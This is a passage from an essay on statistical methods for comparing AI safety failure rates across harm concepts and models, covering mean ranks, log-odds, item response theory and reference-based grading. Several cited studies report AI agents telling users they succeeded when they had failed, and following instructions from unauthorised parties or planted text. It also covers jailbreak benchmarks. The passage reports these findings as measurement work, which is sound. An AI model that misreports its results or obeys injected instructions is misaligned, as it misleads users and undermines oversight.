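Using the constant k is like adding k imaginary prompts to each concept, on which the model fails at its overall rate. It should be large when the concepts' true rates differ little. For model A, comparing the spread of the six original rates with the spread that chance would produce gives an estimate for k of about 93. With k rounded to 100, copyright's rate falls to 3.5% and its rank falls to third, behind medical advice (4.9%) and privacy (3.6%).

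Shrinkage doesn't improve the ranking when every concept has the same number of prompts, because it moves all the rates toward the mean by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. It doesn't make the ranks more certain either. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter shrank teenage conception rates for areas of Scotland, the individual estimates became more accurate, but the ranks became even more uncertain because the estimates were closer together.

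If concepts cannot be separated statistically, it is better to report them as a group than to give them different ranks. For model D, fraud ranks first and is clearly separated from the other five concepts, but those five cannot be divided into groups in the same way. Defamation ranks clearly above weapons, but self-harm lies between them and cannot be separated from either. Any boundary among the five would split a pair whose order is uncertain, so listing each concept's possible ranks summarizes the results more faithfully than grouping the concepts. For model A, the results show little more than that medical advice has a higher failure rate than weapons and probably than self-harm.

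### Dependence on the concept list

Another weakness of mean ranks is that the comparison between two concepts can depend on which other concepts are in the test, and using more prompts would not fix this.

Suppose the testers add two concepts on which model D fails 70% and 65% of the time, and models A, B and C never fail. In A, B and C, the new concepts tie for last place and the original ranks stay the same. In D, they rank second and third, behind fraud, and push the other concepts down two places.

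| Concept | Mean rank, six concepts | Mean rank, eight concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Privacy | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Defamation | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Fraud | 3.25 | 3.25 |

Fraud overtakes defamation, although no model's result on either has changed. Three of the four models still fail more often on defamation. In model D, the new concepts happen to rank between the two, which widens the gap from three places to five.

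After a Friedman test, researchers often compare pairs of items by their mean ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that adding other items to the ranking can reverse the outcome of the significance test for a pair. In one of their examples, two classifiers each win on ten of 20 data sets by equal margins, so a direct comparison shows no difference. When three other classifiers are added to the ranking, the two have mean ranks of 2 and 3.5, and the difference is significant under the standard test.

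The effect also appeared in real data. Benavoli and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 54 data sets and compared the same two in every group of four that included both. The mean-rank test found a significant difference between them in seven of the ten groups. Extra items can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with two classifiers that truly differed, a direct comparison detected this 94% of the time, while the mean-rank test with three irrelevant classifiers in the pool detected it 4.6% of the time.

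Their remedy is to compare each pair directly. The sign test counts how many models fail more often on one concept than on the other, then calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if each model were equally likely to favor either side. Defamation leads fraud by three models to one in this count, with or without the extra concepts.

Benavoli and colleagues generally prefer the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is more powerful than the sign test and also uses the sizes of the differences. For failure rates, those sizes depend on the scale. Between defamation and fraud, model D has the largest gap of the four models in percentage points, but model C has the largest as a ratio, so the Wilcoxon test gives different results on the two scales. The sign test is safer here because it uses only the order within each model.

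Comparing concepts in pairs requires a fair number of models. Four models would all agree on which of two concepts has the higher failure rate one time in eight by chance, so even a unanimous result from four isn't significant. Six unanimous models are enough for one pair chosen in advance. Testing all 15 pairs of six concepts, with a simple correction for the number of tests, requires ten unanimous models that are independent of each other. Pairwise results can also be circular, with most models failing more on X than on Y, most failing more on Y than on Z, and most failing more on Z than on X, which leaves no overall order to report.

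### Noise and real disagreement

When two models rank the concepts differently, the cause may be too few prompts or a real difference between the models. One can begin by measuring how reliable each ranking is on its own:

reliability = variance of the true rates / (variance of the true rates + variance due to chance).

A reliability of 1 means that all the observed spread is real. For the six concepts in the invented table, the estimated reliability is 0.97 for model D and 0.68 for model A. Model A's reliability is lower because its true rates are much closer together. Both models had the same number of prompts, and the chance errors are smaller in model A.

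Real audits of bias have the same problem. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied ten tools for measuring gender bias about occupations to ten leading models. They ranked models rather than concepts, but the same statistics apply. Eight of the tools clearly detected bias. To see whether a tool could also rank the models, they split its questions into halves and correlated the results. Only two tools reached moderate reliability, at 0.56 and 0.57. The tools' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, with a Kendall's W of 0.07 when random rankings would average 0.12.

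The ten models may have been too similar to rank, so Guey and colleagues tested this by adding six older or smaller models, which widened the differences. Reliability rose for several tools, from 0.39 to 0.71 for one that asks models to describe imaginary people. But agreement between the tools remained low. W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, neither distinguishable from chance.

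The tools probably give different results because they measure different things. Tools that force a model to choose between equal job candidates, or to agree or disagree with a statement, mostly found a tilt towards women. Tools that look at what a model writes or assumes by default mostly found male stereotypes. Mistral Large had the strongest bias of the ten models in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but scored exactly zero in the hiring test. Both results can be right, and testing more models would not reconcile them.

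This explanation isn't proven. Guey and colleagues didn't run the two most reliable tools on the weaker models, and with nine models in the main comparison, they could have detected only fairly strong agreement among the tools. They got the same result when they repeated the study for social class. When they repeated it for age, the tools did agree somewhat (W = 0.32), but the agreement was no longer significant after they removed the two tools that gave nearly the same score to every model.

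Guey and colleagues estimate that, to reach a reliability of 0.8 on the ten leading models, the tool with imaginary people would need about 248 questions instead of 40, and another tool would need about 1,000 instead of 32. By the same formula, model A would need about 830 prompts per concept to raise its reliability from 0.68 to 0.9. Extra prompts would make its ranking on this test more stable, but would not make it match the ranking from a second test that defines privacy or fraud differently.

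## Other ways to adjust for a model's overall failure rate

Ranks discard the size of the gaps between concepts. An evaluator who wants to keep that information can subtract each model's overall failure rate from its rate on each concept, divide by the overall rate instead, or convert the rates to a scale on which the models look more alike. All three adjustments keep the concepts in the same order within each model, because each is a strictly increasing function of the failure rate. They differ in how much each model's gaps count in an average across models.

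Here are the averages for the invented table under four of them, with mean ranks for comparison.

| Concept | Difference (points) | Ratio | Two-sided scaling | Centred log-odds | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 5.3 | 1.69 | 0.062 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Privacy | 3.8 | 1.33 | 0.059 | 0.49 | 2.25 |
| Defamation | 0.3 | 1.13 | −0.007 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Fraud | 6.1 | 0.94 | −0.035 | 0.28 | 3.25 |
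| Self-harm | −6.4 | 0.54 | −0.457 | −0.59 | 5.0 |
| Weapons | −9.1 | 0.36 | −0.641 | −1.13 | 6.0 |

Fraud ranks first by difference, third by log-odds and fourth in the other three columns. Self-harm and weapons rank fifth and sixth under every method.

### Difference from the model's mean

The simplest adjustment subtracts the model's overall rate:

difference = p(m, c) − p(m).

Medical advice scores 6 − 2.75 = 3.25 points in model A, and fraud scores 85 − 53.8 = 31.2 points in model D. Fraud still ranks first on average because subtraction does not narrow the wide spread of model D's rates.

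Subtraction assumes that a hard concept adds the same number of percentage points to every model's failure rate. This is implausible when one model fails on 3% of prompts and another on 54%. The difference is still the right figure for counting extra failures, since a difference of 31 percentage points means 31 more failures per 100 requests, whatever the model's overall failure rate.

It also suits comparisons of the same prompts under two conditions. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open-weight systems 264 harmful prompts, first plainly and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a "resilience gap" of 7.57 points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smallest systems and negative for three larger ones, which gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten prompts. Those three may be robust,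 but Maple and colleagues note that a system can also learn to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. The judge may also have made errors.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't guarantee that the result is independent of the baseline. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and the like. Each task has a clean version, the twin, and versions with up to four added hazards:

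- an instruction from somebody other than the user to change the task
- text planted in a record to divert the agent
- a request to change something in an app the task doesn't involve
- an error message that leaves unclear whether an action went through

Lia and Dipta also measured false success, the share of failed runs in which the agent tells the user that it succeeded. The six models with the lowest rates on the twins, 45% to 71%, had the six largest increases when all the hazards were present, ranging from 10 to 36 points. The other ten models had rates of 85% or higher on the twins, and their changes ranged from −6 to +5 points.

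Part of the pattern arises because a model that starts at 96% can rise by at most 4 points. This limit can't explain the whole pattern, because eight of the ten models fell. The same six models also have the largest increases in odds, although GPT-6 Astra's odds ratio is only slightly higher than Claude Opus 5's (1.65 against 1.59).

Chance may also contribute. Claude Fable 5.1 failed only about 21 of the 618 clean tasks, so its baseline of 62% is uncertain by some 10 points either way. If chance made the baseline too low, it made the increase too high by the same amount. The runs that fail with hazards also differ from those that fail without them. A strong model fails few clean tasks, so most of its failures with hazards are new ones, and many of these probably end in a false claim of success. When agents read an instruction from someone without authority, they followed it and reported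 success in about half of the runs. For these reasons, a model's increase is a poor measure of how prone it is to false claims. Anyone comparing the increases should report the baselines beside them.

### Ratio to the model's mean

Dividing by the overall rate instead of subtracting it gives

ratio = p(m, c) / p(m).

Model A's ratio for medical advice is 6 / 2.75 = 2.18, so it fails on medical prompts about twice as often as it does overall. Model D's ratio for fraud is 1.58. The average ratios put the six concepts in the same order as the mean ranks, with fraud fourth. This method assumes that a hard concept multiplies every model's failure rate by the same factor.

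That assumption cannot hold for models that fail often, because no failure rate can exceed 100% and so no ratio can exceed 1/p(m). The cap is 1.86 for model D and 1.25 for a model that fails on 80% of prompts. Model A could reach 6 if all its failures were on one concept. Averages of ratios therefore tend to depend most on the safest models, whereas raw averages depend most on the models with the widest spread in percentage points.

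This influence is a problem because the safest models have so few failures. Suppose a fifth model, E, fails three times in 1,200 prompts, each time on weapons. Its overall rate is 0.25% and its weapons rate is 1.5%, so weapons gets a ratio of 6 and every other concept gets 0. The average ratio for weapons rises from 0.36 to 1.49, which moves it from last place to first, ahead of medical advice at 1.35. By mean rank, weapons would still be last. Ratios also can't be calculated for a model with no failures, because its overall rate is zero.

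Ratios work well when the denominator is far from zero. Lia and Dipta define the cost of a hazard as the share of a model's clean-task passes that disappears when the hazard is added:

cost = 1 − (pass rate with the hazard / pass rate on the twin).

They reported only models that pass at least 30% of the clean tasks, which keeps the division stable. Of the four hazards, unauthorised instructions caused the largest average relative drop in pass rate, 42.2%, and the largest drop for 11 of the 16 models. The average drop was 21.8% for unclear errors, 19.3% for requests to act in other apps, and 9.7% for planted text.

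One of Lia and Dipta's main findings, that hazards hurt the strongest models most, depends on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as ratios. With all the hazards present, the five models with the highest clean pass rates lose 46.7 points on average, and the five with the lowest lose 24.5. But the stronger group starts at 92.9% and the weaker group at 44%, so the stronger group loses 50% of its passes and the weaker group loses a slightly larger share, 56%.

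### Two-sided scaling

A third method measures how far a concept has moved from the model's overall rate towards the nearest limit, 100% above or 0% below. With p for the concept's failure rate and r for the overall rate, the score is

- (p − r) / (1 − r) if p is at least r
- (p − r) / r if p is below r.

A concept scores 1 if the model always fails on it, 0 if the model fails on it at its overall rate, and −1 if the model never fails on it. Other scores give the difference between the concept's failure rate and the overall rate as a share of the largest possible difference in that direction. Comparing scores across models assumes that the same share means the same thing in every model.

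In the invented table, the method does not remove the effect of the overall failure rate, which still determines how high a model's scores can go. Fraud, model D's worst concept, covers 31.2 of a possible 46.2 points and scores 0.68. Medical advice, model A's worst, covers 3.25 of a possible 97.25 and scores 0.03. Even if all of model A's failures were on medical advice, the score would be only 0.14.

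The scores below zero have the opposite problem. In model A, a rate one percentage point above the overall rate scores 0.01, while a rate one point below it scores −0.36. An average over models therefore combines high positive scores from failure-prone models with large negative scores from safe ones. The averages happen to put the concepts in the same order as the mean ranks here, but those for medical advice and privacy differ by only 0.003.

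Two-sided scaling makes more sense inside a single model. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which internal patterns to change while a model is writing. Its concepts are 800 recurring patterns of activations (the numbers a network computes for each word) rather than labels on prompts. For each pattern, it calculates what share of the responses containing the pattern are harmful, shrinks that share towards the overall rate by adding ten imaginary responses, and scales the result. It treats patterns that score above zero as harmful, and steers the model away more strongly from those with higher scores.

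Garg and colleagues calculated the scores separately for each of three models on each of two datasets, so they never compared scores between models. The strength of each change depends on the pattern's score divided by the highest score in the same model. Both scores contain the factor 1 − r, which cancels, so the plain difference p − r would have led to the same changes. For one model and dataset, steering cut the success rate of attacks from 87.3% to 30.6% and hardly altered how often the model refused safe requests. This result supports the steering method, but it is little evidence that the scores can be compared between models.

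*Probing Memes in LLMs* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with a different baseline to test whether models that get question i wrong are also unusually likely to get question k wrong. In this version, p is the failure rate on question k among the models that failed question i, and r is the failure rate on question k among all the models. Since r is measured for each question across all the models, the scaling adjusts for the question's difficulty but not for differences between models.

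Those differences alone can produce positive scores. Suppose half of the models fail 10% of the time on every question, the other half fail 50% of the time, and failures are otherwise independent. Every question then has a failure rate of 30%. The models that fail question i come mostly from the weaker half, so 43% of them also fail question k, and the score is (43 − 30) / 70 = 0.19. The score is positive only because weaker models tend to fail both questions. Peng and colleagues average these scores to measure a question's "risk", so that measure partly reflects how much the tested models differ in overall accuracy.

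### Centred log-odds and logistic regression

The log-odds of failure are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 at a failure rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no limit in either direction. To centre them, subtract the average of the model's log-odds over all the concepts:

centred log-odds = ln(p(m, c) / (1 − p(m, c))) − the model's average.

Medical advice averages 0.70 over the four models. Because e^0.70 is about 2, the odds of failure on medical advice are typically about double those on a model's average concept. The method assumes that a hard concept multiplies the odds by the same factor in every model, which is possible at any overall failure rate. This makes log-odds the most reasonable of the four scales when models differ as much as A and D.

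Fraud ranks third on the log-odds scale, just ahead of defamation, but fourth by mean rank. Defamation has higher log-odds than fraud in models A, B and C, by 0.42, 0.44 and 0.81 (1.67 in total), but fraud is higher by 1.81 in model D, which outweighs the other three. In ranks, defamation leads by one, one and two places in models A, B and C, and fraud leads by three places in model D, so defamation is ahead by four places to three. Log-odds reduce the effect of model D's extreme fraud rate, and ranks reduce it further.

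Low failure rates also cause problems for log-odds. Zero failures give log-odds of minus infinity, so evaluators commonly add 0.5 to both the failure count and the success count. With 200 prompts, the first failure then raises the log-odds by 1.1, while one more failure on medical advice in model D raises them by 0.02.

Centred log-odds estimate the terms of a simple equation,

log-odds of failure = α(m) + β(c),

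in which α(m) allows for the model's general tendency to fail and β(c) measures how hard the concept is. Logistic regression fits the same equation to the individual responses. One would expect it to give much the same order, but on the invented table it puts fraud first.

The reason lies in how the regression chooses β(c). The standard method, maximum likelihood, sets it so that the number of failures predicted for the concept, added over all the models, equals the number observed. If every model answered n prompts on every concept, this means

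n × Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(α(m) + β(c))) = total failures on concept c,

where the sum runs over the models. The values of α(m) are the same for every concept, so the left side can only be larger if β(c) is larger. The concept with the most failures in total must therefore have the highest β(c). Fraud has 206 failures across the four models and medical advice has 200. In a complete table with equal numbers of prompts, logistic regression always puts the concepts in the same order as the raw averages, even with a term for each model.

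The two methods disagree because they weight the models differently and model D's fraud rate doesn't fit the equation. Averaging the centred log-odds gives each of the four models equal weight. Regression gives more weight to rates near 50%, which determine the log-odds more precisely, so model D gets about half of the weight and model A about 6%. If the equation were exactly right, the two methods would differ only by chance.

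Logistic regression is useful when the models answered different numbers of prompts. In the earlier example, pooling made concept X look harder than Y, but regression with a term for each model correctly puts the odds of failure on Y at about 2.2 times those on X. Regression can also handle missing cells and adjust for other recorded properties of the prompts, such as length or role-play.

### Item response theory

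Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams in which people of different ability answer questions of different difficulty. In safety testing, models are the test-takers, prompts are the questions and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

The one-parameter model starts from the equation for logistic regression, applied to single prompts and turned around to predict safe responses. If θ(m) is the model's safety and b(j) is the difficulty of prompt j,

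log-odds of a safe response = θ(m) − b(j).

Solving for the probability gives

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(m) − b(j))).

A model has a 50% chance of responding safely when its safety equals the prompt's difficulty. If prompt 1 is more difficult than prompt 2, then θ(m) − b(1) is smaller than θ(m) − b(2) for any θ(m), so every model is more likely to fail on prompt 1. The order of difficulty is therefore the same for all models. In a complete table, ranking the prompts by total failures gives the same order, for the reason given above.

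The two-parameter model allows some prompts to separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply than others. It multiplies the gap by a discrimination a(j):

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(j)(θ(m) − b(j))).

Plotted against θ(m), each prompt's probability is now a curve with its own steepness. Two curves with different values of a(j) must cross where

θ = (a(1)b(1) − a(2)b(2)) / (a(1) − a(2)).

Suppose prompt 1 has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and prompt 2 has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. A model with θ = 0 fails on prompt 1 half the time and on prompt 2 73% of the time. A much safer model, with θ = 2, fails on prompt 1 12% of the time and on prompt 2 5% of the time. Prompt 2 has the higher difficulty, but only models with θ below 1 fail on it more often than on prompt 1. Evaluators who fit a two-parameter model should therefore compare predicted failure rates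 at a stated level of safety, averaged over each concept's prompts, and not just the values of b(j).

Crossing curves may also explain model D's results. From model A to model D, the log-odds of failure rise by 5.6 on fraud and by 3.0 on medical advice. Fraud may have a steeper curve, making it easy for safe models and very hard for unsafe ones, or model D may have a specific weakness on fraud. Four models aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but testing a model that fails on about 30% of all prompts would help. If fraud has a steeper curve, that model should already fail more often on fraud than on medical advice. If the weakness is specific to model D, fraud should rank about fourth for that model.

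### Safety studies using item response theory

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted two-parameter models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and responses from up to 192 language models. On all eight, a likelihood-ratio test rejected the assumption that every prompt has the same discrimination. The estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so many curves must cross.

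However, the one-parameter model scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks under BIC, a stricter criterion that penalises each additional parameter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, since the two-parameter model needs another parameter for every prompt, which adds hundreds of parameters to estimate from only about 170 language models. Individual estimates can also be unreliable. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to half of the language models, picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination, and fitted it again to the other half. On one benchmark, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. The general finding that curves cross is therefore much better supported than any claim about where the curves for two particular prompts cross.

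The study also raises a problem for every method that relies on one overall failure rate. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models across the benchmarks, and three together explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, usually did badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. If a model refuses more requests of both kinds, it does better on the first test and worse on the second, so its average may hardly change. Evaluators should calculate the overall rate from tests where more caution either raises scores on all of them or lowers scores on all of them.

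A fitted model can also show that a language model doesn't share the common order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic called person-fit, which flags patterns such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. They instructed language models to be as cautious as possible, either only in their weakest category of harm or everywhere. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the statistic flagged 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 35% of those with caution everywhere. Caution everywhere mostly looks like a higher level of safety, which θ(m) accounts for. The statistic is best at detecting irregularities confined to one concept, like model D's weakness on fraud.

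*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-parameter model to six benchmarks with between 29 and 82 models each. On one, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated safety ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The method therefore shows larger differences between models whose percentages are close together. The estimates ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97, so they add little information about the order. The benchmark with 77 models has 1,000 prompts, so the top score of 0.999 represents a single failure, and the large distances near the top depend on a few responses.

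Spagliardi and colleagues also found that a few well-chosen prompts can reproduce a benchmark's ranking of models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 prompts gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full one. Such short tests don't work well for comparing concepts, because six prompts can't cover the benchmark's 314 risk categories and the procedure picks different prompts for different models. They also warn that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models took the test.

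Zhang and colleagues, whose ranking of harm categories appeared earlier, also fitted an item response model to their 1.9 million responses to find out why safeguards fail more often in some languages. In their equation,

log-odds of a safe response = a × [(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)],

θ is the configuration's general safety and δ its adjustment for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is b, the general difficulty of the language is γ, and τ is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. They set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, and chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language to anchor the scale. Without such anchors, the equation couldn't distinguish a hard language from a set of prompts that had all become harder in translation.

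Some of the extra difficulty came from mistranslation. For example, one translation turned a request to "hot-wire a car" into a request to warm it. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The adjustment δ also mattered, because 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family, failed most often in English. An analyst comparing concepts instead of languages could likewise use δ to record model D's weakness on fraud without changing the difficulty of fraud for the other models.

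A single ability was enough for most purposes here. The main factor in the responses was 7.4 times as large as the next one, perhaps because the test counted every refusal as safe and didn't check for excessive refusal. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.3, barely above Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 3.

They also tested how well the equation predicted responses that were not used to fit it, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of safe from unsafe responses. When responses were left out at random, the equation scored 0.939 and the best simple alternative scored 0.894. When a whole language was left out, the equation scored 0.875, while averages by language did no better than guessing. But when a whole model family was left out, the equation scored 0.834, and the average for each prompt and language among the other families scored 0.863. A table of these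 averages might therefore work better than the equation for predicting which prompts will be hard for a new developer's models.

### Grading against reference models

AILuminate compares a model's failure rate on each hazard with a reference rate for the same hazard. Ghosh and colleagues define the relative score as

relative score = p(m, c) / p(reference, c).

The reference comes from the two safest systems that have open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each hazard, it is the higher of their two failure rates. A relative score of 0.5 or less earns Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 earns Good, from 1.5 to below 3 earns Fair, and 3 or more earns Poor. The top grade, Excellent, does not depend on the reference and requires a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The overall grade uses the same rules with all the hazards combined.

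Dividing by the reference systems' failure rate on a hazard adjusts for how difficult that hazard's prompts are. If the testers wrote unusually tough defamation prompts, the reference systems would fail on them more often too, and the relative score would stay about the same. The formula doesn't include the model's overall failure rate, so the score isn't adjusted for that.

Suppose that A and B are the two reference systems in the invented table. Model B fails more often on every concept, so its rates become the reference. Model A then gets Very Good on all six concepts, model C gets Fair on all six, and model D gets Poor on all six. The grades reflect which model is being graded and show nothing about which concepts are hard. The relative scores behind them can also reverse a model's own order, as they nearly do for model D:

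| Concept | Reference rate | Model D's rate | Relative score | Rank within model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 15% | 55% | 3.7 | 3 |
| Privacy | 12% | 60% | 5.0 | 2 |
| Defamation | 9% | 48% | 5.3 | 4 |
| Fraud | 6% | 85% | 14.2 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 4% | 40% | 10.0 | 5 |
| Weapons | 2% | 35% | 17.5 | 6 |

Model D fails least often on weapons and most often on fraud, but weapons has the highest relative score because that is where model D compares worst with its competitors. Dividing each relative score by model D's overall relative score (53.8 / 8.0 = 6.7) adjusts for the model as well. Weapons then scores 2.6 and medical advice 0.5, so model D fails disproportionately often on weapons compared with its competitors, even after adjusting for its overall failure rate.

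Ghosh and colleagues' automated judge tends to flag safe responses as unsafe. They expect the reference to offset much of this bias because the same judge grades the reference systems, but it can't remove the bias entirely. If the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, model A's measured rate on weapons rises from 0.5% to about 1.5% and the reference rate from 2% to about 3%. Model A's relative score then rises from 0.25 to just over 0.5, and its grade drops from Very Good to Good.

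As small open models improve, the reference becomes stricter, so a model's grade can fall even if its behaviour hasn't changed. The jailbreak benchmark avoids this within a single study by using one fixed system as the reference for both plain and attacked prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cautions that a good grade means a system is about as safe as the reference or safer, not that it is free of risk.

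### Choosing a method

The right adjustment depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts do most models handle worst, compared with their other concepts? | Ranks within each model | Hides the size of the gaps |
| How many extra failures does a concept or an attack cause? | Difference from the model's own baseline | Models with widely spread rates dominate the average |
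| How many times its usual rate does a model fail on a concept? | Ratio to the model's overall rate | Unstable for models that rarely fail, capped for those that often do |
| Within one model, is a concept linked to more failures than usual or fewer? | Two-sided scaling | Scores aren't comparable between models |
| How large are the gaps between concepts when models differ greatly overall? | Centred log-odds | One extreme result can still change the order |
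| Which concepts are harder when models answered different numbers of prompts? | Logistic regression with a term for each model | Gives failure-prone models more weight |
| Does the order of difficulty change as models become safer? | Two-parameter item response model | Needs many models |
| How does a model compare with its competitors on one hazard? | Grade relative to a reference | Doesn't show which hazards are hardest |

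## Deciding whether a hazard is hard for a whole family of models

Saying that privacy is "hard for language models" can mean any of three things. Privacy may rank near the top in every model when that model's hazards are ordered by failure rate (a *shared high rank*). Its failure rate may exceed a fixed level in every model (a *shared high rate*). Or every model may fail on the same privacy prompts. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

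### Three claims about a shared weakness

In the invented table, privacy never ranks below third, so it has a shared high rank. But model A fails on only 4% of privacy prompts. If the fixed level is 5%, privacy doesn't have a shared high rate, and medical advice is the only concept that does.

A hazard can also have a high failure rate across models but rank low within each one. Models C and D fail on 5% and 35% of weapons prompts, so both would exceed a 4% limit, although weapons ranks last in each.

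The table can't settle the third claim at all. The four models fail on 8, 24, 36 and 120 of the same 200 privacy prompts. These numbers add up to 188, so it is possible that no two models ever failed on the same prompt. It is equally possible that all eight of model A's failures were on prompts that also defeated the other three. If the models failed independently of each other, the expected number of prompts that all four fail would be

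200 × 0.04 × 0.12 × 0.18 × 0.60 = 0.1.

Even two such prompts would therefore be good evidence that some privacy prompts are hard for all four models.

To establish that a hazard ranks high in every model, evaluators need each model's full ranking and an uncertainty interval for each rank. The table suggests that privacy ranks high in every model but does not establish it, because Model A's results are compatible with any rank for privacy.

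To show that a hazard has a high failure rate in every model, evaluators need to fix a limit in advance and find that each model's interval lies wholly above it. They don't have to adjust the intervals for testing several models, because the claim fails if even one model is below the limit. Model A failed on 12 of 200 medical prompts, which gives an interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%, so even the failure rate for medical advice is not clearly above 5% in all four models.

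The claim about shared prompts requires each model's results on every prompt, preferably from several runs, because a model can fail on a prompt once by chance. Somebody also has to read the prompts, because most of the shared failures in *FINEXAM-10K* were on incomplete questions.

To show that a hazard is a weakness specific to one family, evaluators must also test models outside that family. If fraud has the highest failure rate of any hazard in every developer's models, then fraud is hard for models in general, and its high rank across one developer's models doesn't show a weakness specific to that family.

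### Related models as witnesses

If a model put six hazards in random order, a given hazard would land in the top two a third of the time. Four independent models would all put it there with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%. But if the four models are two pairs of near-copies, the probability is (1/3)², or 11%.

These figures apply to a hazard that the evaluators named before testing. If they pick whichever hazard ranked highest after seeing the results, coincidences are much more common. Some hazard would be in the top two of all four models 7% of the time if the models were independent, and 60% of the time if they behaved like only two independent models.

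Related models may share a base model, training data or a training method, so an oddity in any of these can appear in all of them. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent models a group is worth:

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

Here M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their departures from the general order of difficulty. The formula uses departures because models can also agree when a hazard really is hard. With ρ = 1/3, four models provide as much information as two independent ones, and a hundred provide slightly less than three would, so testing more members of the same family soon adds little. The formula strictly applies to the uncertainty of an average, so it is only a guide for rankings.

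It isn't always obvious which models are related. A company can fine-tune another company's open model or train on its outputs, so models from different companies can resemble each other. Evaluators can group the models by developer, regroup them by base model, and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Tests that allow for families

Suppose that models A, B and C come from one developer and model D from another, and that medical advice and privacy rank in the top three for all four models. How surprising is that?

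Shuffling the ranks shows how often the models would share top-three concepts by chance. The evaluator keeps each model's ranks from 1 to 6, assigns them to the concepts at random, and repeats this many times. If each model gets its own shuffle, two or more concepts end up in every model's top three only 2.4% of the time. But separate shuffles treat A, B and C as unrelated. A fairer test applies one shuffle to the whole family and another to model D. Two or more shared concepts then appear in half of the shuffles, because A, B and C have the same top three and it only has to overlap with model D's.

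A simpler test counts each family once. Averaging the ranks of A, B and C gives the order medical advice, privacy, defamation, fraud, self-harm, weapons. This order has a correlation of 0.6 with model D's, which corresponds to a Kendall's W of 0.80. That is almost the same as the 0.82 for the four separate models, but two random orders of six concepts agree at least this well 12% of the time. When the four models were treated as independent, the equivalent probability was below 1%.

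With more families, the evaluator can remove one family at a time and recompute the mean ranks. If fraud drops from first place to fourth when the evaluator removes one developer's models, its high rank came mostly from those models. In the invented table, removing the first family leaves only model D, so the evaluator would learn very little from this test.

The most demanding test is to predict the order of concepts for a model that nobody has tested yet. The evaluator writes the prediction down first, so they can't choose the hazard afterwards. The orders for models A and B predict model C's order almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. Predicting model D's order from the other three gives a correlation of 0.6 and ranks fraud, D's worst concept, fourth. A successful prediction within a family is therefore weak evidence that the order will hold in other families. The item response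 model for ten languages also did worst at predicting responses from a new model family.

All of these tests are more necessary when the list of hazards is long, because more categories will rank high in every model by chance. AIR-Bench 2024, an early benchmark of this type, has 314 categories. If four independent models ranked them at random, about four categories would land in the top third for every model, or about 35 if the four models behaved like only two independent ones.

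### Evidence of family resemblance

Some of the most direct evidence that models in the same family share an order of weaknesses comes from mathematics. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to school and competition problems from small and large models in two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They used a language model to label the kinds of error in each wrong answer, then ranked the kinds by frequency for the small and large models and compared the rankings.

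| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation | Errors shared in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models, one at a time | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 to 0.84 | 7 or 8 |
| Three Qwen models, combined | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Three Llama models, one at a time | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 to 0.81 | 7 or 8 |
| Three Llama models, combined | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 9 |
| Three Llama models, combined | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 | 4 |
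| Three Qwen models, combined | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.43 | 4 |

The errors of small Qwen models predict those of a Qwen model many times their size well, but those of a large Llama model poorly. The four shared errors in the last two rows may be due to chance, because Wu and colleagues chart 20 kinds of error, and two random rankings of 20 would share five of their top ten on average.

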